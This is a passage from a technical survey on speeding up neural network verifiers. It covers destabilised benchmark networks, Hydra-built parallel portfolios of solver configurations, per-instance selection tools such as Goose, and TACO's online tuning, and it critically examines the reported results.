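|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 41 | 41 | 1.29 | 6.39 |
| nnenum | 41 | 40 | 4.73 | 7.49 |
| α,β-CROWN | 41 | 38 | 1.10 | 12.61 |
| Marabou | 41 | 28 | 1.72 | 6.59 |

The extra neurons alone had little effect on most verifiers. The median running time on the size-matched versions rose by 7% for NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN and by 58% for nnenum, and fell by 22% for Marabou. Most of the added difficulty must therefore come from the instability. It affected the verifiers differently, so their results went from a four-way tie to a range from 28 to 41. α,β-CROWN had the smallest median slowdown but the largest mean, because a few instances took more than 100 times as long.

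The verifiers' ranking changed with the type of network. NeuralSAT had done better than α,β-CROWN on MNIST_FC, but on the convolutional networks of Oval21 it timed out on many destabilised instances that α,β-CROWN solved. On a set of residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, α,β-CROWN slowed down most on instances that had been easy, while NeuralSAT slowed down most on those that had been harder. Li and Nguyen reran 55 of the instances from these two benchmarks on which α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT had timed out, with a limit of 20 minutes. Only seven were solved, so a modest increase in time would not have removed the differences.

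This is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of unrelated networks, because the function, the property and the correct answer all stay the same. It also shows how much a verifier's performance can depend on the way a network is written down. A verifier that simplified ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) to t would undo most of the change before starting its search, so some of the difference between verifiers may come from whether they recognise such patterns.

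ReluSplitter has since become a competition benchmark, with both original and destabilised instances. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, NeuralSAT and ACT solved 108 each, and PyRAT solved 94. NeuralSAT therefore did not repeat the advantage it had on the MNIST_FC instances, even though Nguyen works on both NeuralSAT and ReluSplitter. The competition used newer versions of the verifiers, settings chosen by their developers and a wider mix of networks, and any of these could explain the change.

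Another competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, tests finding counterexamples separately from proving that none exist. Edoardo Manino built 50 of its 100 instances to have a counterexample and 50 to have none. In 2026, NNV and ACT both found all 50 counterexamples, but NNV proved none of the other 50 instances and ACT proved only one. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a newer tool called Bright solved all 100, so a portfolio may add nothing to the best verifier even on a benchmark that exposes a severe weakness in others.

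## Parallel portfolios built automatically from solver settings and whole verifiers

Apart from the two-verifier portfolios in the 79-network study, the gains discussed so far are upper limits calculated from separate runs of each verifier. A program can build a portfolio automatically by searching for members that make up for each other's weaknesses. König, Holger Hoos and Jan van Rijn first did this for neural network verification in research published in 2022, where they ran several copies of the same verifier in parallel, each with different solver settings.

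König and colleagues tested the idea on two verifiers, MIPVerify and Venus. Both encode the network as a MIP and pass it to the optimiser Gurobi. MIPVerify first tightens the bounds on each ReLU's input so that fewer ReLUs need a binary variable. Venus works out which ReLU states cannot occur together and skips those cases. The developers of both tools had kept Gurobi's default settings. König's team selected 62 settings that affect Gurobi's speed, such as how the simplex algorithm chooses its next step.

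No single configuration significantly improved the average time across instances. One configuration could be 500 times faster than the default on one instance but time out on another that the default solved. Two configurations of the same verifier can therefore complement each other as much as two different verifiers.

### How Hydra chooses configurations

König used Hydra, a method that Lin Xu, Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown published in 2010 and first applied to SAT solvers. It adds one configuration at a time:

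1. Find the configuration with the best average running time on a set of training instances, and put it in the portfolio.
2. Search again, but score each candidate on an instance by its own time only where it beats the current portfolio. Everywhere else, use the portfolio's time.
3. Add the candidate with the best score, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds or until the score stops improving.

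If t(θ, i) is the time that configuration θ takes on instance i, and t(P, i) is the time of the fastest member of portfolio P, the score in step 2 is

score(θ, P) = the average over all instances i of min(t(θ, i), t(P, i))

Suppose there are three possible configurations and four instances, with times in seconds:

| Configuration | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Instance 4 | Average alone | Score when added to A |
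|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 30 | |
| B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 32.5 | 25 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 70 | 10 |

Hydra picks A first and C second, although C is the slowest of the three on its own and an ordinary search for good configurations would have rejected it.

The score counts only the fastest member's time on each instance. The original version of Hydra aimed to run only that member by selecting one for each instance. König instead ran the members as a parallel portfolio with one processor core each, so every member uses processor time until the first answer. In the example, A and C together use 2 × 10 = 20 seconds per instance, less than the 30 seconds A uses alone. A and B use 2 × 25 = 50 seconds, so adding B to A would raise processor time even though it improves the score. To prevent such additions, König dropped any configuration that did not reduce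 total processor time on a separate set of validation instances.

A program called SMAC searched for the solver settings. It runs the solver with some settings, fits a model that predicts how other settings would perform, and tries the promising ones next. Building each portfolio took four rounds of two 24-hour SMAC runs, or 192 hours in total, plus validation time.

### The tests and the processor budget

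König used two MNIST classifiers. One had been trained for robustness, and König considered it the hardest to verify of the networks in MIPVerify's original evaluation. The other, mnistnet, came with Venus. For each combination of verifier and classifier, Hydra used 92 instances for training and 92 for validation, which left 9,816 of the 10,000 MNIST test images for testing. Venus also ran on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with 20 instances for tuning and 152 for testing. MIPVerify timed out on more than 80% of the ACAS Xu instances, so SMAC would have had little useful data for tuning it.

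The portfolio and the default had the same total processor time. On the robust classifier, MIPVerify's developers had run Gurobi on all 32 cores of a processor, so König gave that version 1,200 seconds per image. The portfolio had four configurations on four cores:

- Default on 32 cores: 32 × 1,200 = 38,400 processor-seconds
- Default on one core: 1 × 38,400 = 38,400 processor-seconds
- Portfolio on four cores: 4 × 9,600 = 38,400 processor-seconds

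The limit for Venus was 14,400 processor-seconds throughout. König measured performance with PAR10, which works like PAR-2 but counts a timeout as ten times the limit. The averages exclude instances that neither the portfolio nor any default run solved.

| Verifier and network | Default (cores × seconds) | Portfolio (cores × seconds) | Timeouts, default | Timeouts, portfolio | PAR10 gain | Estimated gain in processor time used |
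|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, robust classifier | 32 × 1,200 | 4 × 9,600 | 2,129 | 1,496 | 4.7 | 1.6–1.9 |
| MIPVerify, robust classifier | 1 × 38,400 | 4 × 9,600 | 1,766 | 1,496 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| MIPVerify, mnistnet | 1 × 38,400 | 2 × 19,200 | 157 | 138 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Venus, robust classifier | 1 × 14,400 | 2 × 7,200 | 976 | 610 | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Venus, mnistnet | 2 × 7,200 | 2 × 7,200 | 163 | 58 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
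| Venus, ACAS Xu | 2 × 7,200 | 2 × 7,200 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0–1.2 |

The timeout counts cover all 10,000 images, or all 172 ACAS Xu instances, including those used for tuning. Including the tuning instances makes little difference on MNIST, where they are under 2% of the total, but on ACAS Xu they are 20 of the 172.

### How much faster the portfolios were

The best-known result for MIPVerify, a 4.7-fold gain, compares the portfolio with the weakest of the default runs, in which Gurobi spread one search over 32 cores and evidently wasted much of its computing time. Restricting Gurobi to one core, without any tuning, cut the PAR10 score from 39,772 to 20,117. The portfolio scored 8,478, a 2.4-fold gain over the better default.

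Even this gain comes from solving more images rather than solving the same ones faster. A MIPVerify timeout uses 38,400 processor-seconds but adds 384,000 to the PAR10 total. The portfolio had 270 fewer timeouts than the single-core default, which removes about 104 million seconds of penalties. That is about 12,000 seconds per image across the roughly 8,650 images in the average, compared with a total PAR10 difference of 11,639.

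The last column of the table therefore estimates the gain in processor time. It counts each timeout as the time limit, rather than ten times the limit, and includes the instances that no verifier solved. The gain of 10.3 times for Venus shrinks to about 1.7, and the gain of 7.3 times shrinks to about 2.6. On ACAS Xu, nearly all of the threefold PAR10 gain comes from the one extra instance the portfolio solved. PAR10 is a reasonable score for someone who cares most about timeouts, but a user can't expect processor time to fall by the same factor.

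The portfolios solved more images than the default verifiers. With MIPVerify on the robust classifier, the portfolio solved 378 images on which the single-core default timed out, and missed 108 that the default solved. The number of images whose robustness remained undecided fell from 1,322 to 943, and nearly all of the newly decided images were robust. With Venus on the same classifier, the portfolio solved 379 images that the default had missed, and missed only 15 that the default had solved. The gains were smaller on mnistnet, where both verifiers already solved more than 98% of the images.

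Some of the improvement for Venus may have causes other than combining configurations. By default, Venus adds its own cutting planes and turns off several of Gurobi's cutting settings. König turned off Venus's cuts while building the portfolio so that SMAC could tune all of Gurobi's cutting settings. König did not report a run with Venus's cuts off and Gurobi at its defaults, so the effect of that change alone is unknown. The baseline was also weaker on the robust classifier than on the other networks, because Venus's developers had published no recommended settings for that classifier.

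Choosing a different verifier helped more than tuning MIPVerify did. On the robust classifier, Venus with default settings timed out on 976 images and the MIPVerify portfolio on 1,496, although Venus had less than half the processor time. Combining the two verifiers could have helped further, but their results may conflict. On mnistnet, the MIPVerify portfolio's results imply that at most 70.14% of images had a counterexample, while the Venus portfolio's imply that at least 70.61% did. If both tools were run on the same problems, their results contradict each other on at least 47 images.

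### When the tuning pays for itself

The reported gains leave out the 192 hours of tuning. If tuning used only one processor core, the minimum possible, it took 691,200 processor-seconds. On the estimates above, the four MNIST portfolios would save that much time after roughly 800 to 2,100 images. Tuning would therefore reduce total processor time for someone verifying 10,000 images on one network, but for a hundred images it would be worthwhile only if the extra solved instances justified the added computation.

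The ACAS Xu portfolio saved about five hours at most over the whole benchmark, which is less time than it took to tune. Tuning could still save time overall if the same configurations worked on many similar networks, but König tested each portfolio only on the type of instance for which Hydra had built it.

### Whole verifiers in one portfolio

König suggested that a portfolio could also combine different verifiers. Spek (2023) tested this in a Leiden University master's thesis, *Auto-Verify*, using a software package of the same name. The package installs several verifiers, gives them a common interface, and uses Hydra to build portfolios. It included α,β-CROWN, nnenum, VeriNet and Oval-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs on a GPU.

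Spek built two portfolios for each benchmark. For the first, Hydra chose which verifiers to include and left them at their default settings. For the second, Hydra spent 10% of each round choosing a verifier and 90% tuning it. Spek gave Hydra 24 hours per benchmark, an eighth of the time König had allowed.

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 benchmarks used 100 images per network and a radius of 0.012, as in much of the 79-network study, but the time limit was five minutes instead of an hour. The third benchmark was TLL Verify Bench from the competition. α,β-CROWN was the best single verifier on all three. The table gives total running time, with each unsolved instance counted at the time limit.

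| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN alone | Portfolio with default settings | Portfolio with tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,500 | 55,210 s, 99 unsolved | 36,929 s, 92 unsolved | 40,024 s, 104 unsolved |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,300 | 168,240 s, 482 unsolved | 152,958 s, 430 unsolved | 265,894 s, 808 unsolved |
| TLL Verify Bench | 32 | 6,213 s, 10 unsolved | 6,188 s, 10 unsolved | 6,169 s, 10 unsolved |

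The best portfolio was 1.5 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on MNIST, 1.1 times on CIFAR-10 and 1.007 times on TLL Verify Bench. It solved only 0.3% more instances on MNIST and 1.8% more on CIFAR-10, in line with the small room for improvement among the GPU verifiers in the 79-network study.

On MNIST, the portfolio with default settings mainly saved time on easy instances. nnenum was the fastest member on 90% of the instances solved. The portfolio's median time was 2.5 seconds, against 9.4 for α,β-CROWN, and it saved an average of 7.3 seconds per instance. α,β-CROWN's start-up time, about six seconds in the 2025 competition, may explain most of this saving. A user could probably get much the same benefit without running three tools at once, by running nnenum for a few seconds before starting α,β-CROWN.

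On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the typical instance took slightly longer with the portfolio. The portfolio solved 52 more instances than α,β-CROWN, and these, at 300 seconds each, account for the entire reduction in total time. α,β-CROWN ended in an error on about 294 instances, while Oval-BaB had no errors on this benchmark, so some of the 52 may be cases where one program could process a network that another could not.

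Spek ran every verifier and portfolio alone on a machine with 32 processor cores and two GPUs and measured the time until an answer arrived, without holding processor time equal. This comparison suits a user who needs one answer urgently and has a whole machine free. But if α,β-CROWN uses only one GPU, a user with many instances could run two copies at once on different instances. On MNIST, this would take about 27,600 seconds if the copies did not slow each other down, compared with 36,929 seconds for the portfolio.

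### Why the tuned portfolios did worse

Tuning made the portfolio worse on both large benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, the tuned portfolio took 58% longer than α,β-CROWN alone and left 326 more instances unsolved. Almost all of its failures were errors rather than timeouts. Hydra had chosen two configurations of α,β-CROWN and one of nnenum, and had left out Oval-BaB, the only tool that never crashed on this benchmark.

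Spek blames long running times, varied instances and unreliable software. Running α,β-CROWN once on every CIFAR-10 instance took 47 hours, almost twice Hydra's time budget for building the whole portfolio. SMAC therefore had to evaluate each configuration on a small sample of instances, which could easily miss the networks on which that configuration would fail.

The settings were also a problem, because developers seldom document which values are valid together, and a value that works for one network can crash the verifier on another. When Spek ran α,β-CROWN with randomly chosen settings on MNIST instances, 30% of the runs ended in an undefined error. König tuned Gurobi, which was much easier because it is a mature commercial product whose documentation lists the permitted values.

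A bug may also have affected the results. In the Leiden bachelor's thesis *Investigating the effectiveness of complementary NNENUM portfolios for neural network verification*, Cotino (2025) found that Auto-Verify did not pass the tuned settings to the verifiers when it ran a portfolio, so they ran with their defaults. Cotino does not say whether this bug already existed in 2023. If it did, Spek's comparison of tuned and default portfolios tested only Hydra's choice of verifiers.

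In Spek's results, the two α,β-CROWN configurations in the tuned CIFAR-10 portfolio were fastest on 49% and 47% of the solved instances, about what one would expect from two identical copies. But two default copies should have solved nearly as many instances as one default copy alone, and the portfolio solved far fewer. Sharing the machine might have caused the extra crashes, or the settings might have differed after all. The portfolios with default settings don't have this problem, so their gains of 1.5 and 1.1 are more reliable.

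### Tuned copies of nnenum

After fixing the bug, Cotino tested whether Auto-Verify could do for nnenum what König had done for MIPVerify and Venus. The portfolios contained one, two or three configurations of nnenum, and Hydra had 24 hours to build each. Cotino also varied the number of tuning instances from 8 to 512, and tried tuning on one network structure instead of three. nnenum suited the experiment because it runs on a CPU and rarely crashes on MNIST.

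Every tuned portfolio did worse than nnenum with default settings, including those tuned on more instances or on only one network structure. The default had a mean running time of 47 seconds, 143 timeouts and a PAR10 score of 339. The 17 portfolios tuned on three network structures had mean running times of 51 to 93 seconds, 161 to 433 timeouts and PAR10 scores of 346 to 624.

This is weak evidence against complementarity between nnenum configurations. Dividing the processor among several copies could slow a portfolio, but portfolios with a single tuned configuration, which did not have to share the machine, were also slower than the default, even on the instances that Hydra had used for tuning. A working tuning program should at least find a configuration that performs about as well as the default on its own training instances. Cotino suspects that another bug remains in the software.

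Some of the published figures are also questionable. With 16, 32 and 64 tuning instances, the results for one and two configurations are identical in mean time, timeouts and PAR10 score. Two different portfolios would be very unlikely to match on all nine figures. A proper test of the idea would first check that Hydra can improve a single configuration, and then measure whether adding a second one helps.

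### From MIP solvers to GPU verifiers

Automatic portfolios have produced their strongest results with MIPVerify and Venus, which are no longer the best verifiers. Both leave the search to a general-purpose optimiser, unlike GPU tools such as α,β-CROWN. König acknowledges that tuning can't extend a verifier to networks far beyond those it can already handle. A portfolio that makes MIPVerify several times better may therefore still solve fewer instances than a newer tool with default settings.

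König's method may be most directly useful today inside the newer tools. Tuned Gurobi settings might help α,β-CROWN on the smaller networks that it passes to a MIP optimiser. We don't yet know how much tuning would help with the rest of its work, if at all. GPU verifiers also have to choose which ReLU to split and how long to spend improving each bound, and the best choices may differ between instances.

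The developers' hand-tuning for the competition suggests that these choices matter. According to Spek, α,β-CROWN sometimes used several configurations within one benchmark. But the competition results do not show what an automatic method would achieve.

Running several configurations in parallel is also harder on a GPU. König could give each copy of Gurobi one core of a 32-core processor. Auto-Verify gives each GPU verifier a whole card, so a machine with two cards can run only two at once. Spek found that large networks quickly filled a card's memory even when the verifier processed few cases at a time. Two configurations sharing a card could therefore run out of memory as well as slow each other down. For GPU tools, a short sequential schedule or a single well-chosen configuration may be more practical than a parallel portfolio.

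A 2026 paper by Konstantin Kaulen and Hoos applies automatic configuration to α,β-CROWN itself. A related study, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), suggests one way to reduce the computation such tuning requires. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos automatically tuned methods for training networks that are easier to verify. Running a complete verifier on every candidate network would have taken too long, so they used a fast incomplete verifier during the search and saved complete verification for the final evaluation. They often found better settings than those previously published.

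The shortcut does not transfer directly to tuning a verifier, because the aim there is to reduce the complete verifier's own running time. A search could instead start with short time limits and give only promising configurations the full limit. However, this might favour configurations that are quick on easy instances and discard those that solve the hard ones, where a portfolio can help most.

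## Choosing a method for each instance

Per-instance selection predicts which method will finish first, to avoid most of the computation a parallel portfolio requires. *Goose* (Scott, Pan and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool of that name that uses such predictions to divide its time among 14 procedures, and reports a PAR-2 score 47.3% lower than α,β-CROWN's on the instances of the 2021 competition.

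That gain looks much larger than the few percent of extra instances that other tools could have added to α,β-CROWN in 2025 and 2026. Some of the difference arises because PAR-2 counts speed as well as solved instances. The rest depends on how Goose works and what it contains.

### How Goose divides its time

Goose first rewrites the question as a set of subproblems, using a method from DNNV, the interface used in the 79-network study. Each subproblem asks whether some input in a box can produce an output y that lies in another box and satisfies a list of linear inequalities, Ay ≤ b. The answer is sat if any subproblem has a solution and unsat otherwise. For example, if a controller must neither turn left nor climb in some region, Goose would treat "it turns left" and "it climbs" as two subproblems. The number of subproblems can grow exponentially for complicated properties, though Scott and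 colleagues rarely saw this.

Next, Goose describes each subproblem with about 500 numbers. Scott's doctoral thesis, *Meta-Solving via Machine Learning for Automated Reasoning* (2024), presents a later version that uses 196, including the size of the network file, the number of layers of each type, the spread of the weights and the share of unstable neurons.

An eight-layer neural network takes these features and a code for one of the 14 procedures. It predicts the logarithm of that procedure's PAR-2 score on the subproblem and the probability that the answer is sat. Goose averages this probability over the procedures and starts with the subproblem most likely to have a counterexample, because one counterexample ends the run.

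Six of the 14 procedures are complete. Two of these are nnenum and Marabou's implementation of the Reluplex algorithm. The other four translate the whole instance, two for the MIP optimisers Gurobi and SCIP and two for the SMT solvers cvc5 and z3. The remaining eight procedures are two gradient-based attacks, two random searches for counterexamples, and four methods that pass approximate bounds to Gurobi or SCIP.

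Goose divides the available time among them with a softmin. If x_j is the prediction for procedure j, its share is

share_j = exp(−x_j) / (the sum of exp(−x_k) over all procedures k)

Since x_j is the logarithm of a predicted time, exp(−x_j) is simply 1 divided by that time. A procedure that should take twice as long gets half as much. With three procedures and 30 seconds, the allocation might look like this:

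| Procedure | Predicted time | 1 / predicted time | Share | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 s | 0.5 | 66.7% | 20 |
| B | 5 s | 0.2 | 26.7% | 8 |
| C | 20 s | 0.05 | 6.7% | 2 |

Without the logarithm, a softmin over the predicted times would give A about 95% of the 30 seconds and C less than a millionth of a second. This is close to running A alone and relying on the prediction being right. The 2022 paper mentions only "predicted runtimes", but the thesis specifies their logarithms.

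If no procedure succeeds, Goose starts another round with a longer limit. The idea is that most runs are either very short or very long, so it makes sense to try everything briefly first. In the thesis version, the first round lasts 30 seconds and later rounds get exponentially longer.

A wrong prediction can still cause a long delay. Suppose A and B both fail on the instance above, and C needs exactly the 20 seconds predicted. C's share reaches 20 seconds only in a round of at least 300 seconds. If each round is twice as long as the last, the first such round is the fifth, which starts after 450 seconds. A and B then use another 448 seconds before C runs, so the answer arrives after 918 seconds. To reduce such delays, the thesis version adds features that record failures, such as an attack having run for ten seconds without success, so the predictions and the shares change between rounds.

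Scott and colleagues trained the predictor on 10,000 instances from their own random generator. None came from the competition, which makes the test much more convincing. They ran every procedure on each instance for up to 30 seconds, which took at most 49 days of computing and needed to be done only once. Because of the 30-second limit, a procedure that needs 31 seconds gets the same PAR-2 score of 60 as one that needs a week, so the predictor can't learn to tell them apart.

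### Where the 47.3% comes from

The evaluation covered more than 800 instances and 13 competition tools. Goose's PAR-2 score, summed over all instances, was 42,917, compared with 81,456 for α,β-CROWN and 96,584 for VeriNet.

In the thesis, Goose's score rises to 50,765 and its gain falls from 47.3% to 37.7%. Scott does not explain the change. The original score is within 0.4% of 42,764, the thesis's figure for a virtual best verifier over all the tools, including Goose. The later score is more plausible, because a real selector would be unlikely to come that close to a perfect one.

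Scott also ran Goose with some of its techniques switched off, and repeated the evaluation on more than 1,500 instances from the 2022 competition. The percentages below compare each total with α,β-CROWN's.

| Version | PAR-2, 2021 | Change | PAR-2, 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 81,456 | | 162,076 | |
| Goose, growing time limits only | 109,041 | +33.9% | 176,079 | +8.6% |
| Goose, selection only | 67,260 | −17.4% | 147,065 | −9.3% |
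| Goose, both | 50,807 | −37.6% | 138,060 | −14.8% |
| Goose, both, with subproblems ordered | 50,765 | −37.7% | 122,883 | −24.2% |
| Virtual best of the competition tools | 52,044 | −36.1% | 69,764 | −57.0% |

(The thesis's text gives the 2022 gain as 25.6%, but its scores work out to 24.2%.)

Selection alone accounts for slightly less than half of the 2021 gain. Growing time limits alone leave Goose well behind α,β-CROWN, but they help a lot once the predictions are good enough to put likely winners first. The second and fourth rows use the same procedures and growing limits and differ only in selection, which cut the score by 53% in 2021 and by 22% in 2022. This is good evidence that a program can predict useful differences between verification methods from features of the instance.

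Ordering the subproblems did almost nothing in 2021 but supplied more than a third of the gain in 2022. Goose produces only one subproblem for each robustness instance, so the 2022 improvement from ordering must have come from other kinds of property. A user who only checks robustness shouldn't expect that improvement.

In 2021, Goose did slightly better than the virtual best of the competition tools, so some of its success must come from procedures that those tools lacked or implemented less well. Its components include only two of the 13 tools, Marabou and nnenum, which ranked fifth and sixth with scores of 285,863 and 333,131. They don't include α,β-CROWN or the three tools that ranked just behind it, although Goose does use auto-LiRPA, the bounding library behind α,β-CROWN, and models its attacks on α,β-CROWN's.

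The headline figure therefore compares two verifiers that each combine several methods. Measuring what selection adds to a portfolio would require comparing Goose with the best of its 14 procedures running alone, but Scott gives no score for that procedure. Gurobi was usually the strongest back end for the complete methods, but SCIP was up to seven times faster on several instances, so choosing a back end for each instance could save at least some time.

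PAR-2 also makes it hard to tell how many more instances Goose solved. With a five-minute limit, each unsolved instance adds 600 seconds, so solving 51 more instances quickly would account for the whole 2021 gain in the thesis. The thesis shows the number of solved instances only in a plot. Goose's developers also chose its procedures after the 2021 instances were public, which may have helped them even though the predictor never trained on those instances.

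In 2022 (bottom row of the table), a perfect choice among the competition tools would have cut α,β-CROWN's score by 57%, and Goose achieved less than half of that reduction. A portfolio evidently had much more room to help in those years, at least when speed counted. Goose was not among the seven tools ranked in 2025, so these results don't show whether it would still beat α,β-CROWN.

### Selecting among four Gurobi configurations

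König's parallel portfolio for MIPVerify is a cleaner test of selection because its four members differ only in their Gurobi settings. A selector that picked the fastest member for each image would give the portfolio's results with one processor core instead of four. In a Leiden master's thesis, *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification*, Kareem (2023) tried this on the robustly trained MNIST classifier, using König's running times for all 10,000 test images.

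Kareem extracted two sets of features from each MIP and removed constants and duplicates, leaving 81 features from a program based on the optimiser CPLEX and 363 from SCIP. Some are counts of variables and constraints, while others require the optimiser to begin solving the problem. Kareem gave AutoFolio, a program that chooses and tunes a selection method, 48 hours to find a good selector. It trained on nine tenths of the images and chose configurations for the remaining tenth, and Kareem repeated this until every image had been in the test set.

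Each configuration had 9,600 seconds per image. The scores below are PAR10 averages, in which a timeout counts as 96,000 seconds.

| Method | Average PAR10 | Images unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Default configuration | not given | 2,658 |
| Single best configuration | 16,483 | 1,650 |
| Selector with CPLEX features | 16,610 | 1,665 |
| Selector with SCIP features | 16,554 | 1,660 |
| Virtual best configuration | 14,831 | 1,496 |

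Both selectors did slightly worse than using the single best configuration for every image. Researchers often express such results as the share of the gap that a selector closes:

closed gap = (single best − selector) / (single best − virtual best)

A perfect selector scores 1, and one that only matches the single best configuration scores 0. Kareem's selectors scored between −0.08 and −0.01, whatever the settings. They picked the fastest configuration for 29% to 32% of the images. Always picking the configuration that was most often the fastest would have been right for 33%.

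AutoFolio fell short because the ordinary features did not predict running times well enough. When Kareem gave it the actual running times as features, it closed 99% of the gap. Excluding the time spent computing features improved the average by only 13 seconds. The ordinary features describe MIPs in general, and measures designed for networks, like those in the Difficulty Profile, might separate the configurations better.

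There was also little to gain, because the single best configuration missed only 154 images that another configuration solved. The penalties for those timeouts make up about nine tenths of the gap. A selector therefore had to recognise those images, 1.5% of the total, and any mistake on the rest risked turning a solved image into a timeout. With the CPLEX features, the selector solved 8 images that the single best configuration missed, but failed on 23 that configuration had solved.

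Using one better configuration for every image mattered far more, solving 1,008 more images than the default with the same time limit. König's parallel portfolio left 1,496 images unsolved, compared with 1,766 for the default given equal processor time. The best single configuration left 1,650 unsolved with a quarter of that time. Much of the portfolio's advantage in solved images on this classifier therefore seems to come from one of its members, although König found that no single configuration significantly improved the average running time.

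Kareem had more success predicting the answer itself. With timeouts excluded, a simple classifier using the SCIP features predicted whether the default configuration would return sat or unsat with 98% accuracy. Always guessing unsat would have scored 89%, because few of the solved images had counterexamples. When timeouts counted as a third outcome, accuracy fell to 85%. A verifier could use the predicted answer to choose whether to try an attack or a proof first, much as Goose uses its predictions to order subproblems, though the prediction doesn't prove anything about robustness.

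### Learning settings from the instance itself

A selector may be useless on a network unlike those it was trained on. Wu, Barrett and Narodytska avoid this in *Cubing for Tuning* (2026) by learning from pieces of the instance itself. Their method, TACO (Tuning Algorithm Configuration Online), builds on cube-and-conquer, a technique from SAT solving that splits a hard problem into thousands of pieces, called cubes, and solves them in parallel. Pieces of one instance tend to resemble each other, so settings that work on a few of them may work on the rest.

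For neural networks, TACO uses Marabou to split an instance and to solve the pieces. It chooses among 12 combinations of settings: four values for how often Marabou splits on a neuron instead of an input, and three rules for choosing the neuron. The extended version of *Cubing for Tuning* (2025) gives these numbers.

1. Split the instance into 4,096 pieces.
2. Try pieces at random, with random settings, until 30 of them have taken between 10 and 50 decisions (case splits) to solve. Easier pieces reveal nothing about the settings, and harder ones would take too long to solve repeatedly.
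3. Search for the settings that need the fewest decisions in total on those 30 pieces.
4. Compare the new settings with the default on 15 harder pieces, which take between 50 and 100 decisions.
5. Solve everything that remains with the new settings if they did better. If they did worse, try them briefly on each piece and then switch to the default.

The search in step 3 moves from one combination of settings to a similar one. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a change for the worse with probability

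exp(β × (old cost − new cost))

where β controls how strict the search is. With β = 0.01, it would accept a rise from 600 to 650 decisions 61% of the time, and a rise from 600 to 900 only 5% of the time. Accepting some bad moves keeps the search from getting stuck at settings that are merely better than their neighbours.

Wu and colleagues tested TACO on two benchmarks, with eight processor cores and one hour per instance. NAP tests whether a certain pattern of active neurons guarantees a certain classification, and AltLoop tests whether a robot's navigation network can send the robot round in an endless loop. Neither is a robustness benchmark in the sense used so far, but both require the same kind of search.

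| Method | NAP solved (of 235) | AltLoop solved (of 259) | Total time on AltLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube-and-conquer, default settings | 163 | 259 | 93,764 s |
| Cube-and-conquer with TACO | 216 | 259 | 66,532 s |
| Marabou's own parallel mode | 216 | 258 | 108,459 s |

The 53 extra instances on NAP look like a triumph for learned settings, but TACO did not find new settings for a single one of the 235 instances. Ordinary cube-and-conquer works on each piece until it is finished. While collecting pieces for tuning, TACO instead gives each piece a small budget and moves on, and in doing so it came across counterexamples. Goose's short first round exploits the same effect. A user could get this benefit by changing the order of the search, without learning anything. (The running times published for NAP need some caution. The total for ordinary cube-and-conquer comes to 335 hours, although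 235 runs of at most an hour cannot exceed 235.)

AltLoop gives better evidence for learning. TACO found new settings for 53 of the 259 instances and cut their total time by 44%, from 46,761 to 26,161 seconds. These instances account for three quarters of the overall saving of 29%. The remaining quarter came from instances where TACO kept the default, so something else must have caused it, such as the order in which Marabou processed the pieces.

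All 53 new settings split less often on inputs and more often on neurons than the default, and 45 turned off input splitting altogether. Researchers generally expect input splitting to work best for networks with few inputs, and these networks have at most 20. The search found nothing better than the default on the benchmark's other 206 instances, so even closely related instances can need different settings.

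Learning took 2,489 seconds on AltLoop, about ten seconds per instance and 4% of TACO's total time. It took 8,955 seconds on NAP, or 38 seconds per instance, although that time also produced the counterexamples. Some of the learning time is recovered, because a piece solved during tuning doesn't have to be solved again. König's portfolios needed 192 hours of tuning for each network before they could save any time.

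The validation step seems worthwhile. *Cubing for Tuning* reports a test on a SAT formula in which TACO tuned on one piece instead of 50. In two of ten runs, TACO learned settings that did badly on the rest of the formula. Validation rejected them both times, and without validation the run became much slower than with the default settings.

TACO helps only when an instance is hard enough to yield many subproblems of moderate difficulty. It is also unclear how much it would help a stronger verifier, since the tests on neural networks used only Marabou. α,β-CROWN splits hard instances into many subproblems too, so it could in principle collect similar data. But it bounds many subproblems at once on a GPU, and trying different settings on individual ones could disrupt this batching.

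### When selection beats parallel running

A parallel portfolio avoids the wrong choices a selector can make, but it uses more processors, and its members slow each other down when they share a machine's memory.

A simple model makes the trade-off concrete. Let a be the time the fastest verifier takes on an instance and b the time a wrongly chosen one takes. Let k be the number of verifiers, and s the factor by which running them together slows each one. A selector that is right with probability p uses pa + (1 − p)b processor-seconds on average, ignoring the cost of features. A parallel portfolio uses ksa. Selection is therefore cheaper when

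p > (b − ksa) / (b − a)

Suppose the fastest verifier solves an instance in a = 10 seconds, any other takes b = 100 seconds, and running verifiers in parallel doesn't slow them down. With two verifiers, a selector must pick the faster one 89% of the time to match the processor time of running both in parallel. With four verifiers, it needs only 67% accuracy, because the parallel portfolio uses four cores. If b is 15 seconds, even a random choice between two verifiers uses less processor time than running both.

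If cores are idle and only elapsed time matters, k does not belong in the formula. Selection then cannot win unless there is a slowdown, and with a slowdown of 20% it would have to be right 98% of the time in the first example.

Accuracy alone can mislead because b varies so much between instances. In Spek's MNIST experiment, nnenum was the right choice for 90% of the solved instances, yet α,β-CROWN had the lower total time when each ran alone. A few wrong choices that each add five minutes can outweigh hundreds of right ones that each save seven seconds.

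The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from SAT solving. Earlier studies had mostly estimated the performance of parallel portfolios from separate runs, which assumes that s = 1. In *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?*, Kashgarani and Kotthoff (2021) measured that performance by running up to 32 solvers at once on a 32-core machine. They used 39 solvers and 381 formulas from the 2018 SAT competition, with a time limit of 5,000 seconds.

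| Solvers running at once | Runs that timed out | PAR10 of the fastest solver on each formula |
|---|---|---|
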